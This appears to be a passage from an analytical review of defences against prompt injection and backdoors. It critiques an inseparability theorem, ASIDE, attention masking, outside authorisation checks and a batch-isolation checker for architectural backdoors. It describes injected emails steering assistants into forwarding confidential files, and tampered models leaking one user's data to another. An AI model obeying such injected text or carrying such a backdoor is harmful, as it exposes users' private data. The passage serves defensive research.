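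The measure cannot support that conclusion. Suppose four tokens have the activations $(1, 0)$, $(-1, 0)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ without a prompt. A restrictive prompt changes their second numbers to 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, while a permissive prompt changes them to −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Each prompt has a CKA of 0.97 with the original, so their profiles match. The CKA between the two prompts is exactly 1, because one set of activations is the mirror image of the other. Yet a later layer that reads the second number gets opposite values under the two prompts and can therefore produce opposite decisions. Usama and Chang note that equal scores do not imply identical activations.

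Subtracting the averages also means that CKA would stay at 1 if a safety prompt added the same vector at every token, however large the vector was. Usama and Chang cite evidence that refusal depends on a single direction, so a safety prompt could plausibly cause a uniform shift along that direction, which CKA would miss. The questions were also general ones about facts, reasoning and writing, where a safety instruction is unlikely to change much.

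Patching gave causal evidence for 16 of the 17 models, where restoring the original activations in the most-changed layers altered the output more than restoring them in the least-changed layers. But this test measured how much of the output looked like code on ten programming tasks, so it does not show how safety prompts work. The study supports the claim that models process personas and output formats across many layers better than it supports the claim that they barely act on safety instructions.

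### The inseparability theorem

Existing methods make attacks succeed less often but do not rule them out. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) claim to prove that no mechanism inside a network that processes instructions and data together can be guaranteed to prevent every attack.

A weaker requirement than noninterference is that the model must make the same control decisions for any two untrusted inputs with the same meaning. Control decisions include refusing, calling a tool and writing to memory. Untrusted text may affect these decisions through its meaning but not through its spelling, encoding or meaningless additions. This requirement does not capture prompt injection very well, because an assistant that obeyed every instruction in every email, however the sender phrased it, would meet it.

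#### The error formula

The proof begins with the problem of working out where a representation came from. If trusted and untrusted sources are equally common, even the best possible classifier has an error rate of

$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{TV}).$$

TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of representations, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Suppose 90% of trusted representations fall where no untrusted ones occur, 90% of untrusted representations fall where no trusted ones occur, and the remaining 10% of each follow the same distribution in a shared region. Then TV is 0.9. The classifier is right outside the shared region and can only guess inside it, so it is wrong on half of the remaining 10%, or 5% of all representations.

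In an ordinary model, single embeddings from trusted and untrusted inputs are certain to overlap, because "the" has the same embedding in a system prompt and in an email. Pant and colleagues compared the token frequencies of published system prompts and user messages, and found a shared probability ($1 - \text{TV}$) of 0.517 to 0.547 for three tokenizers. The best guess of a single token's source, without context, would therefore be wrong about 26–27% of the time.

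#### How much rests on the overlap assumption

A language model can use context when it judges a token, though, because by the later layers the token's representation can also reflect its position, the surrounding words and the role markers. Pant and colleagues assume without proof that the distributions of these representations overlap, and the formula then gives an error above zero.

They defend the assumption by arguing that a model with fully separated representations could not process user input in the same space as instructions. But one number in each activation could be 1 for trusted text and −1 for untrusted text, while all the others represent content in a common form. The distributions would then never overlap, so TV would be 1 and the error would be zero. Whether training produces such a number depends on the model, so a general argument cannot settle it.

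Their measurements do not settle it either. They took 300 system prompts and 300 user messages, averaged each one's activations in Llama 3.1 8B, and compared the two groups using maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart distributions are according to a chosen notion of similarity. The discrepancy was 0.61 at the first layer tested, peaked at 0.91, and fell to 0.76 at the last. It cannot replace total variation, because it can be small even when two distributions never overlap. For example, if trusted text always produced even numbers and untrusted text always produced odd ones, the discrepancy could still be close to zero if neighbouring numbers counted as similar. The two groups also contained different texts, so the comparison mixes differences in role with differences in subject.

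#### From no guarantee to certain failure

The rest of the proof relies on more than the error formula. Untrusted text reaches the control decisions through attention, and there are infinitely many ways to write the same content, while training can cover only finitely many of them. Pant and colleagues conclude that correct behaviour on the training examples cannot guarantee correct behaviour on all the others. That conclusion is correct, but it also applies to any program tested only on examples.

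The last step, that the requirement fails on some untested input, does not follow. Suppose a small model adds up a weight for each word and calls a tool when the total exceeds 1. If a filler word has weight zero, the model makes the same decision however many times that word is added, including numbers of times nobody tested. Finite training could have produced that weight. The general argument therefore shows only that training on examples does not guarantee that the requirement holds on untested inputs.

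Existing models often fail to keep trusted and untrusted inputs apart, and the better evidence comes from attacks. Pant and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which strings with no relevant meaning switched aligned models from refusing to complying. But in their own test, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B refused the harmful request under all five injection techniques, and only the length and framing of their replies changed.

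#### Whether the theorem covers ASIDE

Pant and colleagues exempt ASIDE from their result, describing it as exactly the kind of separation the result calls for. The first part of the proof does fail for ASIDE, because a rotated embedding will almost never equal an unrotated one, so the source can be recovered at the input with essentially no error.

The theorem's exemption requires a label that survives every layer and that attention cannot alter. ASIDE applies its rotation once, and all later layers are ordinary, so by the paper's own conditions the theorem applies to ASIDE. Data tokens still contribute to the sum that determines a tool call, and only training discourages the model from obeying them. A network can represent the source of a sentence perfectly and still follow instructions in it, which is consistent with the attack rates of around 50% on StruQ.

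### Designs that block the path

Pant and colleagues also exempt separate encoders, hard attention masks and policy checks outside the model. They describe these designs without building or testing them, but the drawbacks of each depend largely on how it works.

With separate encoders, one network processes the trusted instructions and another processes the untrusted text, and they communicate only through a restricted interface. Suppose the second network can pass on only one of eight categories for an email, such as "invoice" or "invitation". The email can then convey at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits to the first network, however it is written. That is enough to sort mail but not to summarise it. Allowing a long vector instead makes summaries possible but also lets instructions through, much as a concept score can carry information beyond its concept.

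A hard mask keeps a single network but removes some of its connections. Suppose a position that decides on a tool call has a match score of 2 with the user's request and 5 with the email. Normal attention gives the email about 95% of the weight. The mask replaces the email's score with minus infinity, so the email gets exactly zero weight whatever it contains.

Blocking only the direct connection is not enough, because the email can still influence the decision through a draft summary that the deciding position can read. The developer has to treat everything computed from untrusted text as untrusted too, including words the model wrote after reading it. Position numbers can also leak information, since a longer email pushes every later token further along. A safe design would make the decision before the email enters the sequence or give the deciding position a fixed number. The decision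 then cannot depend on what the email says, so an instruction such as "accept the invitation if it is for Friday" needs some other controlled route.

#### Authorisation outside the model

Bhattarai and Vu leave the network as it is and treat it as untrusted. In their design, the model proposes an action from a fixed list, with its details in a set format. An ordinary program then checks the proposal against written rules and the user's permissions, and only approved actions run. If the program is correct and every action has to pass through it, no output from the model can cause a forbidden action. This follows almost directly from the definition and holds for any model, even one that follows an injected instruction completely.

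The guarantee covers only what the rules forbid. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that a user who is allowed to send email can still send harmful email. If the rules let the assistant forward invoices, the check will also approve forwarding them to the stranger's address. To prevent this, the system has to record where the address came from. Bhattarai and Vu attach labels such as "untrusted" and "confidential" to information and check them before it moves. A rule could then require the user's confirmation before confidential files go to an address from an untrusted email. The same rule would also interrupt her when she does want to send a file to somebody who wrote to her. A developer also has to write rules for every tool, and the system won't block harmful actions those rules miss.

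For an assistant that can spend money or send private data, an outside check is the most practical of these designs, because it works with existing models and engineers can audit it. Role embeddings can still reduce how often the model proposes harmful actions that the check's rules allow. Zverev and colleagues likewise see ASIDE as complementing system-level controls.

### Keeping users apart when their requests share a batch

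Servers group requests from several users into a batch and run them through the model together to make full use of their processors, so the trust boundary between those users lies within each batch. Unlike an assistant that reads email, a server can satisfy noninterference completely, because answering one user never requires another user's data.

*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler et al., 2025) showed that someone who tampers with a model's design before distributing it can break the separation between users, so that one user's request exposes or alters another's answer. The change added 19 operations to a model with more than 4,000. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal it because it stays inactive on almost every input.

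Their defence, the Batch Isolation Checker, examines the model's operations instead of its behaviour on examples. It takes the model as a graph that lists every operation and where its inputs come from, and then works as follows:

1. Give each input value a label that identifies its user. Everything from user 1 gets $(1, 1)$, and everything from user 2 gets $(2, 2)$.
2. Follow the operations in order. When an operation combines values, label the result with the smallest first number and the largest second number among them.
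3. At the end, check that user 1's output still has the label $(1, 1)$, user 2's has $(2, 2)$, and so on.

Adding two of user 1's values gives $(1, 1)$. Adding one of user 1's values to one of user 2's gives $(1, 2)$, and the unequal numbers mean that the result mixes users. The pair does not identify every contributor, since $(1, 3)$ may or may not include user 2, but any mixture is enough to reject the output. Storing two numbers for each value also takes less memory than storing a full list of users.

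If all the final labels are right, the checker has proved noninterference for every possible input, including rare ones that would activate hidden behaviour. However, it can also reject a harmless model. For example, it gives $x_1 + 0 \cdot x_2$ a mixed label even though user 2's value has no effect. A developer then has to examine or rewrite the flagged operation.

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 519 collections of models from a public repository. It proved some models safe and found potential interference in others. The checker currently needs a model in ONNX, a standard format for storing such graphs, with sizes that do not depend on the data. Somebody also has to specify which dimension of each input separates the users, and the checker does not yet support every operation. Its proof covers only the stored graph, so a fault in the software that later compiles and runs the graph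 could still mix two customers' requests.
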